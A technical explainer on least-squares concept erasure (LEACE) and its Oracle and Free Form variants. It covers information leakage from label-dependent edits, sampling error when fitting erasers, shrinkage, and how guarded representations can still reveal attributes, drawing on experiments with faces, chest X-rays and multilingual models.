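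In the image generator SDXL, steering and the LEACE version turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. Gaintseva and colleagues used FID, a statistical distance between two sets of images, to measure how much each edit altered images of other things. The LEACE version altered images of cows less than steering did (25.2 versus 42.7), and also images of dogs (20.8 versus 28.6), but it altered images of legislators more (28.2 versus 24.6).

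The gap was larger when Llama-2-7B-chat was edited to replace toxicity with helpfulness. A second model rated from 0 to 10 how well the text still expressed four unrelated concepts, such as politeness and mathematics. The unedited model scored 8.46. At five times the basic correction, the steered model scored 3.11 and the LEACE version scored 8.47. Steering did not reduce toxicity at that strength, and the LEACE version reduced it only slightly, from 0.371 to 0.346. The results suggest that correcting for the covariance protects unrelated content, and that this protection matters more as the edit gets stronger. But these edits go well beyond erasure, so the results don't measure the damage from erasing a concept once.

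## Smaller edits that use the label or a nonlinear function

LEACE makes the smallest change that erases the concept using only an affine function of the representation. The change can be smaller if the edit also uses the label or is nonlinear. A function of the representation alone has to change identical vectors in the same way, even if one describes a woman and the other a man, and an affine function can't use a nonlinear classifier's better guess at the label. EleutherAI has published the smallest edit of each kind. Both edits still bring the representation's covariance with the label to zero, so for a one-hot label they guarantee linear guardedness, as LEACE does.

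### Oracle LEACE

Suppose we know the true label of every example that we want to edit. The edited vector $X'$ can then depend on $X$ and $Z$ together, and the problem becomes

$$\min_{X'} \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert X' - X\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{Cov}(X', Z) = 0,$$

where $X'$ ranges over all random vectors with finite variance. *LEACE* gives the solution in an appendix, under the name *Oracle LEACE*, and EleutherAI explains it in a blog post.

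The proof follows the geometric one for LEACE, but the space of vectors now contains every random variable with finite variance, not just weighted sums of the coordinates of $X$. For each coordinate $X_i$, we need the nearest variable that is perpendicular to all the coordinates of the label. To find it, we subtract the projection of $X_i$ onto the span of those coordinates, which is the part of $X_i$ that a linear regression on $Z$ explains. Doing this for every coordinate, and leaving the mean where it was, gives

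$$X'_{\text{oracle}} = X - \Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^+\,(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z]).$$

Unlike a probe, this regression predicts the representation from the label.

For a one-hot label, the regression predicts the class mean, so Oracle LEACE subtracts from each vector its own class mean and adds the overall mean. Each class moves as a rigid block and keeps its shape. With two classes, labelled 0 and 1, let $p$ be the share of class 1 and $\delta$ its mean minus the mean of class 0. The formula becomes

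$$X'_{\text{oracle}} = X + (p - Z)\,\delta.$$

If the classes are equally common, each moves half of $\delta$ toward the other. If 90% of the biographies describe women, the women's vectors move a tenth of $\delta$ and the men's move nine tenths, because moving the smaller group farther keeps the total squared change as small as possible.

In the earlier example with eight biographies, the women had the values 1, 1, 1, −1 and the men −1, −1, −1, 1. Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.5 from each woman's value and adds 0.5 to each man's, which gives a mean squared change of 0.25. Moving only the women gave a mean squared change of 0.5. LEACE has just one coordinate here, so it has to map everyone to the same number, which gives a mean squared change of 1.

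### Free Form LEACE

Often nobody knows the label of a new example. In a second post, EleutherAI keeps the requirement that the edit depend on $x$ alone, but allows any function $r(x)$, however nonlinear. The solution, *Free Form LEACE*, replaces the label with its conditional expectation,

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Z \mid X = x].$$

For a one-hot label, $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities given the vector $x$.

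The replacement works because a function of $X$ has the same covariance with $Z$ as with $f(X)$. Once $X$ is known, $r(X)$ is fixed, so averaging $r(X)Z^\top$ over the remaining uncertainty in the label gives $r(X)f(X)^\top$. The constraint $\operatorname{Cov}(r(X), Z) = 0$ is therefore the same as $\operatorname{Cov}(r(X), f(X)) = 0$. This is the oracle problem with $f(X)$ as the label, and its solution is the residual from regressing $X$ on $f(X)$:

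$$r_{\text{free}}(x) = x - \Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ff}^+\,\big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big),$$

where $\Sigma_{ff}$ is the covariance matrix of $f(X)$. The oracle problem allows edits that use extra information, but its solution here depends only on $x$, so no function of $x$ can do better.

EleutherAI proves a more general version in which the edit may also depend on the input the network computed the vector from, such as the text of the biography. Because the text determines the vector, the best prediction from the text is at least as good as the best prediction from the vector, so the edit can be even smaller.

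### What each restriction costs

LEACE fits the same pattern, but it regresses $X$ on $\hat Z$, the best linear prediction of the label, instead of on the label $Z$ or its conditional expectation $f(X)$. The three edits differ only in this variable, which has covariance $\Sigma_{XZ}$ with $X$ in each case.

For a label with two classes, coded as a single number, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is one column $g$. If $S$ stands for the variable in the regression, the change is $-g\,(S - \mathbb{E}[S])/\operatorname{Var}(S)$, and its expected squared length is $\lVert g\rVert^2/\operatorname{Var}(S)$. A variable that varies more therefore gives a smaller edit. The variance of $\hat Z$ is $R^2\operatorname{Var}(Z)$, with $R^2$ taken from the linear regression of $Z$ on $X$. The costs of Oracle LEACE, Free Form LEACE and LEACE are, in that order,

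$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{R^2\,\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

The inequalities hold because an orthogonal projection never makes a vector longer. *The linear conditional expectation in Hilbert space* (2020) describes the conditional expectation as an orthogonal projection onto the functions of the observed variable. Here, projecting $Z$ onto all functions of $X$ gives $f(X)$, and projecting $f(X)$ onto the smaller set of affine functions gives $\hat Z$, so neither projection can increase the variance.

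The mean squared change made by LEACE is therefore $1/R^2$ times that of Oracle LEACE. In the four-point example where $X_2 = X_1 + Z$, the label equals $X_2 - X_1$, so $R^2 = 1$ and all three edits are identical, which means that knowing the true labels would not make the edit smaller. In the example with variances 1 and 100, $R^2$ is about 0.25, and the mean squared change is 0.5 for Oracle LEACE and 1.98 for LEACE.

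The difference in edit size between LEACE and Oracle LEACE is largest for weak concepts. Suppose a representation has one coordinate with a variance of about 1, and the means of two equally common classes are only 0.01 apart. Oracle LEACE shifts every value by 0.005, which is a mean squared change of 0.000025, while LEACE has to remove the whole coordinate, which is a mean squared change of about 1.

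### A label with added noise

For example, all three edits differ in size when $X = Z + N$, where $Z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and $N$ is independent standard normal noise. The covariance of $X$ and $Z$ and the variance of $Z$ are both 1, and the variance of $X$ is 2, so $R^2 = 1/2$.

To find $f$, compare the two normal densities at $x$. The density for $Z = 1$ is $e^{2x}$ times the density for $Z = -1$, so the probability that $Z = 1$ is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, and

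$$f(x) = \frac{e^{x} - e^{-x}}{e^{x} + e^{-x}} = \tanh x.$$

Numerical integration gives a variance of about 0.5504 for $\tanh X$, slightly more than the 0.5 of the linear prediction.

| | Edited value | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle LEACE | $x - z$ | 1 |
| Free Form LEACE | $x - 1.817\tanh x$ | 1.82 |
| LEACE | 0 | 2 |

Oracle LEACE removes the label and leaves exactly the noise, while LEACE removes the noise too. Using the label halves the mean squared change here, whereas allowing a nonlinear function reduces it by only 9%. LEACE therefore makes a larger edit than Oracle LEACE mostly because it doesn't use the label.

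The free-form edit maps 1 to −0.38 and 3 to 1.19, so small positive values become negative and offset the large ones that stay positive. The class means coincide, but edited values above 0.41 come only from original values above about 2.18, and more than 99% of those have $Z = 1$. A nonlinear probe could therefore still get information about $Z$ from the edited values. LEACE prevents this here by setting every value to 0.

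### Estimating the conditional expectation

Besides means and covariances, Free Form LEACE needs $f$, which amounts to the best possible nonlinear classifier, with correct probabilities as well as correct answers. In 768 dimensions hardly any two examples lie close together, so we can't estimate $f(x)$ by averaging the labels of nearby vectors. EleutherAI suggests approximating $f$ by training a neural network on a large dataset. Its demonstration uses a toy problem where $f$ has an exact formula, so it doesn't show how well the approach works on a language model.

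Errors in the estimate can also break the guarantee. Suppose we replaced $\tanh x$ in the example with added noise with an overconfident classifier that outputs 1 for positive $x$ and −1 for negative $x$. Its variance is 1, so the formula would give $x - 1$ for positive values and $x + 1$ for negative ones. The class means would be about 0.32 and −0.32, so a linear probe could still detect the label.

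For a two-class label, a small correction restores the guarantee. For any score $s(x)$ that correlates with the label, the edit

$$r(x) = x - g\,\frac{s(x) - \mathbb{E}[s(X)]}{\operatorname{Cov}(s(X), Z)}$$

has zero covariance with $Z$, as one can check by substitution. It costs $\lVert g\rVert^2/(\rho_s^2\operatorname{Var}(Z))$, where $\rho_s$ is the correlation between the score and the label. A poor score then makes the edit larger but doesn't make the erasure incomplete. For the overconfident classifier, the cost is 2.15, which is more than LEACE's. A nonlinear score is therefore worth the trouble only if it correlates with the label more strongly than the best linear prediction does, and the covariance in the denominator has to come from data on which nobody trained the classifier.

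### How Oracle LEACE can add information

More seriously, oracle LEACE can make the label easier to recover with a nonlinear classifier. In the example of the eight biographies, the edit gives the women the values 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, and the men −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Both means are 0, so the label is linearly guarded, but no woman shares a value with a man any more. A lookup table can now classify all eight people correctly, while the best classifier of any kind got six right before the edit. Mutual information with gender rises from 0.19 bits to 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common classes.

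This happens because Oracle LEACE shifts each vector by an amount that depends on its label. If the original values sit on a recognisable grid, the shift moves the two classes onto different grids. Even if the class means differed by only one part in a million, the edit would barely change the values, but the edited values would still determine the label.

An edit that depends on $x$ alone can't do this. The data processing inequality states that

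$$I\big(r(X);\, Z\big) \le I(X;\, Z)$$

for every function $r$, where $I$ is Shannon's mutual information. The inequality covers both LEACE and Free Form LEACE. It doesn't cover Oracle LEACE, whose output is a function of $X$ and $Z$ together. Nor does it protect the version of Free Form LEACE that also uses the original text, since information that was in the text but not in the vector could enter the edited vector.

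A nonlinear edit could still make the label easier for a small network to find, without adding any mutual information. But LEACE can't reduce the lowest loss a neural network can reach if the network's first layer is affine and its weights are unrestricted. That layer can absorb the matrix $P^*$ and the constant, so the network could compute from the original vectors anything it can compute from the edited ones. This argument doesn't extend to Free Form LEACE, because an affine layer can't absorb $f$.

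### Evidence that networks exploit the leak

A post by EleutherAI warns against training on Oracle LEACE data, partly because in preliminary experiments a deep network trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than one trained on the original data. The post gives no figures, datasets or architectures, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't show how large the effect is. Quirke and Belrose later observed the same effect in some image classifiers, using a quadratic edit that depends on the label.

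More detailed evidence comes from medical statistics, where researchers routinely remove a nuisance variable by regressing each feature on it and keeping the residuals. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested this procedure using the label that a classifier should predict as the variable to remove. This is the same as Oracle LEACE, apart from a constant shift. They also applied it to the test examples, which requires knowing those examples' true labels, so the scores measure leakage, not useful accuracy.

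On ten public datasets, logistic regression got worse after the edit, as the theory predicts. Decision trees improved on eight of the datasets, and random forests and small neural networks on seven each. On bank customer data, a two-level decision tree went from an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.98, although the edited features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals. To rule out that the edit had merely uncovered a hidden signal, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled the features before the edit, which destroyed any relationship with the label. On the shuffled features, the tree scored 0.48 without the edit and 0.99 with it.

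One mechanism they identified appears in the eight biographies. When a feature has only two values, the edit generally produces four, two for each class. If the feature is perfectly balanced between the classes, the values don't shift and nothing leaks. But in a simulation, swapping just two values raised the score from 0.52 to 1.00.

Network activations are much closer to continuous, so this mechanism may matter less for them, but skewed distributions can also leak information. With 100 random features unrelated to a numerical target, a random forest explained 23% of the target's variance after the edit when the features were skewed, and none when they were normally distributed. This is consistent with the example with added noise, where the classes differ only in their means, so the oracle edit makes them identical and removes all information about the label.

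The leak can also affect tasks other than predicting the erased label. Hamdan and colleagues trained random forests to detect ADHD from speech recordings of 126 people. Removing a depression score, which had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis, raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.91. The AUROC still reached 0.84 with shuffled features, so most of the apparent skill could come from leaked depression scores. Similarly, a profession classifier trained on vectors from which Oracle LEACE had "erased" gender could rely on gender more than one trained on the original vectors. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* infers a similar leak from a model that did slightly better after sex, age and education were removed, but the differences were small.

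EleutherAI suspects that Oracle LEACE is most useful on the activations of a frozen model, which cannot learn the traces the edit leaves. Interpretability researchers often have labels for all their inputs, so the method is practical for them.

Even then, it erases the recorded label but not necessarily the trait behind it. Tello Ayala and colleagues point out that if the variable removed is a noisy measurement of a feature, the residual can retain a noisy version of that feature. In their example, the measurement has a 0.7 correlation with the feature. A linear function of the residual still explains 51% of the feature's variance, even though the residual is uncorrelated with the measurement. LEACE would remove the feature completely if applied to that feature alone.

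## Fitting the eraser from a finite sample

The LEACE formula uses the mean, covariance and cross-covariance of a whole population of representations. In practice, people estimate these from labelled examples. The estimates are never exact, and their errors affect how completely the edit erases the concept and how much else it changes.

### Computing the edit in one pass

A program can estimate the three quantities without storing the vectors. It keeps the running means $\bar x$ and $\bar z$ of the representations and the labels, plus two tables of summed products, $A$ (with $d \times d$ entries) and $B$ (with $d \times k$). When example $n$ arrives, it updates them:

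$$
\begin{aligned}
\bar x_n &= \bar x_{n-1} + \tfrac{1}{n}(x_n - \bar x_{n-1}), \qquad \bar z_n = \bar z_{n-1} + \tfrac{1}{n}(z_n - \bar z_{n-1}),\\
A_n &= A_{n-1} + (x_n - \bar x_{n-1})(x_n - \bar x_n)^\top,\\
B_n &= B_{n-1} + (x_n - \bar x_{n-1})(z_n - \bar z_n)^\top.
\end{aligned}
$$

Dividing $A$ and $B$ by $n$ gives the estimates $\hat\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\hat\Sigma_{XZ}$. Adding up the raw products and subtracting the means at the end also works, but it loses precision when the mean is large compared with the spread.

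An eigendecomposition of $\hat\Sigma_{XX}$ then gives the whitening matrix $W$. A much cheaper decomposition of $W\hat\Sigma_{XZ}$, which has only $k$ columns, gives perpendicular unit vectors that span those columns. With these $\ell$ vectors as the columns of a matrix $U$, the projection in the LEACE formula is $\Pi = UU^\top$, and the edit becomes

$$r(x) = x - (W^+U)\,(U^\top W)\,(x - \bar x).$$

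The matrix $U^\top W$ reduces the vector to $\ell$ numbers, and $W^+U$ turns those numbers into a correction. For erasing gender from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, $\ell = 1$, so the edit takes about 1,500 multiplications per vector, compared with almost 590,000 for multiplying by the full matrix.

Fitting takes time proportional to $nd^2 + d^3$, as He and colleagues note. The first term comes from the running sums and the second from the eigendecomposition. The language-model experiments in *LEACE* fitted the erasers on $2^{22}$ tokens, about 4.2 million. Storing that many BERT vectors in single precision would take about 13 gigabytes, but their covariance matrix takes 2.4 megabytes.

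### The concept-erasure library

In EleutherAI's Python library, `concept-erasure`, the `LeaceFitter` class keeps the running statistics, accepts new batches through its `update` method, and computes the edit only on request. The `LeaceEraser` class stores the finished edit. According to the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)* reproduces, the fitter uses memory proportional to $d^2$, while the eraser uses memory proportional only to $dk$, so users may want to discard the fitter once they have the eraser.

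The README includes a test on 2,048 artificial examples with 128 features. EleutherAI trains a logistic regression before and after the edit and checks that its largest coefficient falls from above 0.1 to below 0.0001. The eraser and the second regression use the same examples, so the test checks the code but not how well the edit works on new data.

The README doesn't describe any settings for shrinkage or numerical tolerance. But in June 2023 Belrose wrote on GitHub, in *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation* (norabelrose, 2023), that the library had started using shrinkage to make its covariance estimate more reliable for small samples. Shrinkage mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix.

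### Exact on the sample, approximate elsewhere

Equal class means are equivalent to linear guardedness under every distribution, including the one that gives each of the $n$ fitting examples probability $1/n$. The guarantee is therefore exact on the fitting sample, up to rounding, however small the sample is.

For new data with two classes, let $\delta$ be the difference between the class means in the population and $\hat\delta$ the difference in the fitting sample. The fitted matrix $\hat P$ satisfies $\hat P\hat\delta = 0$, so after the edit the population means differ by

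$$\hat P\delta = \hat P\delta - \hat P\hat\delta = \hat P(\delta - \hat\delta).$$

The mean difference that remains after erasure is the error in the estimated mean difference, minus any part of that error along $\hat\delta$. The concept is fully erased on new data only if $\hat\delta$ is parallel to the true mean difference, or if the true means are equal.

The exactness on the fitting sample can also mislead someone who tests the edit by training a probe on half of that sample and evaluating it on the other half. The class means are equal over the whole sample, so if each class is split evenly between the halves, any difference between the class means in one half is reversed in the other. The probe will then tend to do worse than chance on the second half, which doesn't mean that the concept is especially well hidden. A fair test needs examples that weren't used to fit the eraser.

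### How much an attacker could recover

How large is the remaining difference? Suppose that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, and choose coordinates in which that covariance is the identity. If the fitting sample has $n_1$ independent examples of one class and $n_0$ of the other, the error $\hat\delta - \delta$ has variance $1/n_1 + 1/n_0$ in each coordinate. The edit removes one of the $d$ dimensions. If the concept is strong, so that $\delta$ is long compared with the error, the remaining squared distance between the class means is about

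$$D^2 \approx (d-1)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right).$$

When the classes are equally common, the best linear classifier has accuracy $\Phi(D/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table gives the result for $d = 768$. In the last column, the attacker doesn't know the true means and estimates them from a fresh sample as large as the one used to fit the eraser.

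| Examples per class | $D$ | Accuracy of an ideal linear attacker | Accuracy of an attacker with an equally large sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 73% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 58% | 56% |
| 100,000 | 0.12 | 52.5% | 51.7% |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and assume Gaussian classes with equal covariance, independent examples, a strong concept and an attacker who knows that covariance. Less of a weaker concept remains after the edit. For example, if a linear classifier could reach only 84% accuracy before the edit, an ideal attacker could reach about 70% after an edit fitted on 1,000 examples per class. Tokens from the same document resemble one another, so they are probably not independent, and 100,000 tokens may provide less information than 100,000 separate texts.

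These accuracies depend only on the null space of the edit, the line through $\hat\delta$, so a better covariance estimate would not lower them. Mean Projection and full-rank SAL would therefore leak just as much as LEACE if fitted on the same sample. The attacker's advantage over chance shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so halving the advantage takes about four times as many examples.

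A concept is harder to erase when one class is rare, because the error depends mostly on the smaller of $n_1$ and $n_0$. With 100 examples of one class, $D^2$ is at least 7.7 for a strong concept in 768 dimensions, even if the other class has a million examples.

### Too few examples for the covariance

The covariance estimate affects how far the edit moves each vector, because with two classes that distance depends on the vector's component along $\hat\Sigma_{XX}^+\hat\delta$. Inverting the covariance gives large weights to the directions in which the sample varies least. In a small sample, many of these directions have low variance only by chance.

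The effect is easy to calculate for Gaussian classes whose within-class variance is the same in every direction. The table, again for $d = 768$, compares the part of the mean squared change due to within-class variation with its value when the covariance is known.

| Examples per class | Change on the fitting sample | Change on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.04 times | 27 times |
| 500 | 0.23 times | 4.3 times |
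| 1,000 | 0.62 times | 1.6 times |
| 100,000 | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |

With 400 examples per class, the total sample is barely larger than the number of dimensions. The edit barely changes the examples used to fit it, but it changes new vectors far more than necessary. So the mean squared change, too, should be measured on held-out data.

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the sample covariance is singular, and using the pseudoinverse amounts to assuming that directions with no variation in the sample never vary. Unless some examples coincide or otherwise depend on one another, a linear function can then predict every label in the sample perfectly. LEACE therefore acts on that sample just as Oracle LEACE would, shifting all examples in a class by the same amount. This doesn't carry over to new vectors, because the function fits the noise in the sample.

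Nearly singular covariances also cause a numerical problem. Computed eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the software needs a tolerance below which it treats them as zero. The whitening matrix magnifies rounding errors if the tolerance is too low, and part of the concept can survive even on the fitting sample if it is too high. Suppose that in one direction the class means differ by 0.001 and the standard deviation within each class is 0.0001. The total variance is only about $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$, which a high tolerance would treat as zero, but a probe could multiply this direction by 10,000 and separate the classes almost perfectly. He and colleagues used double precision for all their eraser and covariance computations, which allows a lower tolerance.

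### What shrinkage trades away

Shrinkage replaces the estimated covariance with

$$\tilde\Sigma = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma_{XX} + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma_{XX})}{d}\,I,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest variances and lowers the largest, so the inverse exists and no longer depends so heavily on directions that the sample happens to underrepresent. The code that Belrose posted starts from a standard formula that chooses the amount of shrinkage from the data.

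Shrinking the covariance doesn't weaken the guarantee on the fitting sample. If $W$ comes from $\tilde\Sigma$ and is invertible, then $W^{-1}\Pi W\hat\Sigma_{XZ} = \hat\Sigma_{XZ}$, so the edit still sends $\hat\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero. However, the edit is no longer the smallest possible change on that sample. At $\alpha = 1$ the edit is the orthogonal projection, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is LEACE.

In the earlier example with variances 1 and 100, shrinkage with $\alpha = 0.1$ raises the mean squared change from 1.98 to 2.47, and $\alpha = 0.5$ raises it to 14.1, compared with 50.5 for the orthogonal projection. Light shrinkage therefore increases the change only slightly, but heavy shrinkage loses most of the advantage of an oblique projection. When the variances are equal, the orthogonal projection is already optimal, and full shrinkage would avoid the 27-fold increase at 400 examples per class.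 The proof that LEACE never increases the variance of its fitting data doesn't apply to a shrunk covariance, which may matter when editing several layers in a row.

The cross-covariance is also noisy. Even if the concept and the representation are unrelated, their sample covariance is almost never exactly zero, so exact LEACE still removes as many directions as the rank of $\hat\Sigma_{XZ}$. This wastes one dimension for a gender label, but it could erase most or all of the representation if the concept is itself a long vector. For embeddings learned from data, Tello Ayala and colleagues use a regularised adaptation of LEACE instead.

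### Leakage measured on held-out data

He and colleagues measured the difference between fitting data and new data on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of faces with labels such as "smiling" or "wearing earrings". They tested 85 pairs of attributes with four image encoders that each produce vectors of 768 numbers. No person appeared in both the fitting data and the test data. After LEACE, the AUROC of a logistic regression on the fitting data was exactly 0.5, as it has to be. On new people, the average AUROC of linear attackers was between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder.

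These values are close to what sampling error would produce. Each eraser was fitted on roughly 93,000 images. With that many, the Gaussian calculation gives an ideal attacker an AUROC of about 0.55 if half of the faces have the attribute, and 0.58 if a tenth do. The real attackers had only about a quarter as many images as the eraser, so they should score somewhat lower than the ideal one.

Chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital illustrate the problem with rare classes. He et al. adapted LEACE to hide whether a patient had a chest tube by equalising the means separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. Among patients without a collapsed lung, only about 100 images in the fitting data showed a tube. For new patients in this group, a linear attacker reached an AUROC of 0.651 after erasure. This fell to 0.502 when the fitting data included the images to be released. So when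 releasing a fixed set of vectors that all have labels, it makes sense to fit the eraser on that set.

Under the Gaussian calculation, the AUROC could reach about 0.97 for a strong concept with 100 examples in the rarer class, far above the measured 0.651. But the attacker had only about 24 examples of a tube in this group, and the concept may not have been strong enough for the approximation to hold. For very small classes, the calculation therefore gives only a loose upper limit.

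### New languages and retrained models

A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if the new data come from a different population. If the class means in the new population differ by $\delta'$, the difference after the edit is $\hat P(\delta' - \hat\delta)$, which does not approach zero however precisely $\hat\delta$ estimates the difference in the original population.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, used LEACE to separate the language of a sentence from its meaning. They fitted erasers for three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 2,560 sentences from each of 12 languages, and plotted sentences from another dataset in two dimensions. After erasure, the vectors from the 12 languages mixed together, but those from six languages not used in fitting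 still clustered somewhat by language. The part that LEACE removed also separated these six languages clearly, so the erasers removed some of the information about them but not all.

Traces of languages not used to fit the eraser remain, as expected from the geometry. An eraser for 12 languages removes at most 11 dimensions, which contain the differences between those 12 averages. The average for a thirteenth language usually lies partly outside those dimensions, and the eraser doesn't remove that part. The evidence comes from plots, which show that traces remain but not how accurately a probe could identify the unseen languages.

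Yamamoto and colleagues fitted the erasers on weighted averages of all the token vectors in a sentence, but applied them to each token vector separately. Because the edit is affine and the weights add up to 1, averaging the edited tokens gives the same result as editing the average. The guarantee therefore still covers the sentence averages, but not the individual tokens.

Retraining the model also changes the population. Yamamoto and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B while keeping the original eraser, then fitted a new one to the retrained model. The subspaces spanned by the top 50 eigenvectors of the two erasers' matrices differed by 40.3° on average and by up to 75.1°. They suggest that this drift may explain why fine-tuning helped less than editing the vectors directly, and propose refitting the eraser during training. The angles are hard to interpret because an eraser for 12 languages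 removes at most 11 dimensions, so most of the 50 eigenvectors must describe something else.

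## What a guarded representation can still reveal

Sampling error and changes in the population weaken LEACE's guarantee on new data. Even when the class means are exactly equal, linear guardedness only limits how well linear predictors can do under a convex loss. Someone may still recover the concept by choosing a classifier that minimizes the number of errors rather than a convex loss, by using a nonlinear classifier, or by combining the representation with other information about each person.

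### Decisions with a cut-off

Suppose two classes are equally common and the representation is a single number. Class 0 always has the value 0. Class 1 has the value 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 otherwise, so its mean is $0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot (-9) = 0$. The means are equal, and the best logistic regression gives every example a probability of one half. Yet the rule "class 1 if the value exceeds 0.5" is right for all of class 0 and 90% of class 1, so its overall accuracy is 95%. Ranking examples by their value gives an AUROC of 0.9.

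The score $x - 0.5$ has the same cut-off, but its cross-entropy is 0.93, compared with 0.693 for a constant guess, because the 5% of examples at −9 add so much to the loss. As in the example with eight biographies, this doesn't contradict the guarantee, since neither accuracy nor AUROC is a convex loss. The same rule is even more accurate when the tail is more extreme. If class 1 has the value 1 in 99% of cases and −99 in the rest, the rule is right 99.5% of the time.

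With one coordinate, an attacker can find the cut-off by trying every value. In 768 dimensions, finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general. This is one reason people minimise convex losses instead, but doing so on guarded data gives a constant prediction. The linear attackers that He and colleagues used on photographs of faces were logistic regressions, so their near-chance results are little evidence of how well an attacker could do by searching for a good cut-off directly.

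The cut-off may also come from a classifier that someone trained for another purpose. For yes/no decisions, *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* proves that if no linear cut-off predicts gender much better than always guessing the more common gender, then the decisions of a linear classifier, say for sentiment, can't reveal much about gender either. This is because any rule for guessing gender from a yes/no answer is a cut-off on the classifier's score. But the theorem assumes a limit on how accurate linear cut-offs can be, which LEACE doesn't provide. In the example above, a sentiment classifier that happened to cut at 0.5 would sort people almost perfectly by class.

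### Softmax outputs and stacked classifiers

Even the reassuring result fails when there are more than two possible answers. For example, four biographies could be represented by two coordinates, the first of which is 1 for doctors and −1 for lawyers. The women are at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the men are at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The mean for each gender is $(0,0)$, so LEACE would leave these vectors unchanged. A single linear cut-off can correctly classify at most three of the four people by gender.

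A linear classifier trained to predict which of the four quadrants a point is in could have the weight vectors $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$. A softmax, the function inside cross-entropy, turns its four scores into probabilities. For the woman at $(1,1)$, these are about 0.78 for her own quadrant, 0.105 for each neighbouring one and 0.014 for the opposite one. The two quadrants that contain women have a total probability of 0.79 for each woman and 0.21 for each man. This total is a linear function of the softmax outputs, so a second linear classifier applied to those outputs recovers gender without error.

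*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* generalises the construction to any data that flat boundaries divide into regions, each with only one value of the concept. There is then a softmax classifier whose predicted labels reveal the concept almost completely. This result corrects an argument from early work on linear erasure that a network's last layer can't use a concept that no linear function can detect. The argument holds for the layer's scores, whose class averages are equal, but a language model passes its scores through a softmax before it picks a word. *LEACE* mentions the leak in a footnote, noting that the stacked arrangement is no longer linear. The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, and a profession classifier whose boundaries don't line up with the regions may reveal much less.

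### Information within task groups

With the same four points, an attacker who knows the profession can determine the gender exactly from the second coordinate. Among the doctors, this coordinate is 1 for the woman and −1 for the man, and among the lawyers the values are reversed. It is an exclusive-or of profession and gender, recording only whether the two labels match. The coordinate is statistically independent of gender, so no classifier can predict gender from it alone.

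He and colleagues use this arrangement to separate two ways of learning a sensitive label. The first, which they call *imputation*, needs only the task label. For example, someone known to be a nurse is more likely to be a woman. The second is *conditional leakage*, the extra information the vector gives about the sensitive label among people with the same task label. A guarantee about overall means doesn't rule out conditional leakage.

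If the task and the concept are correlated, the two kinds of protection conflict. Suppose that 80% of women and 20% of men in a dataset are nurses and the rest are surgeons, and that a linear score is on average $d$ higher for nurses than for surgeons of the same gender. If women and men in the same profession had equal average scores, women would score $0.6d$ higher overall because more of them are nurses. Linear guardedness requires the overall averages to be equal, so women must score $0.6d$ lower on average than men *within* each profession, and the edited score therefore still carries information about gender among nurses.

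He and colleagues derive the general rule by splitting the covariance with the concept into parts. Let $q$ be the share of people in task group 1. For each task group $w$, let $\mu_w$ be the mean edited vector, $\rho_w$ the share of people with the concept, and $c_w$ the covariance between the edited vector and the concept within the group. Under linear guardedness,

$$0 = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

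If the concept is more common in one task group than the other, and the group means still differ, the last term isn't zero. At least one of $c_0$ and $c_1$ is then nonzero, so a linear predictor can detect the concept within the corresponding group. SPLINCE can't avoid this because it is designed to preserve the difference between the task means. A perfect nonlinear eraser can't avoid the problem either. As He and colleagues prove, a vector that is fully independent of the concept but still informative about a correlated task must reveal something about the concept once the task label is known.

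### Measuring conditional leakage

For a realistic test, He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from the New Zealand hospital mentioned earlier. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive label was whether the image showed a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Guessing the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.886.

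They compared LEACE with TC-LEACE, the variant that equalises the means within each diagnosis. TC-LEACE applies LEACE to a label with two components, one per task group, and removes at most two dimensions. The table gives AUROCs on new patients for RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on chest X-rays. Except where noted, the attacker could use either logistic regression or a small neural network.

| | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
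|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting the tube within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

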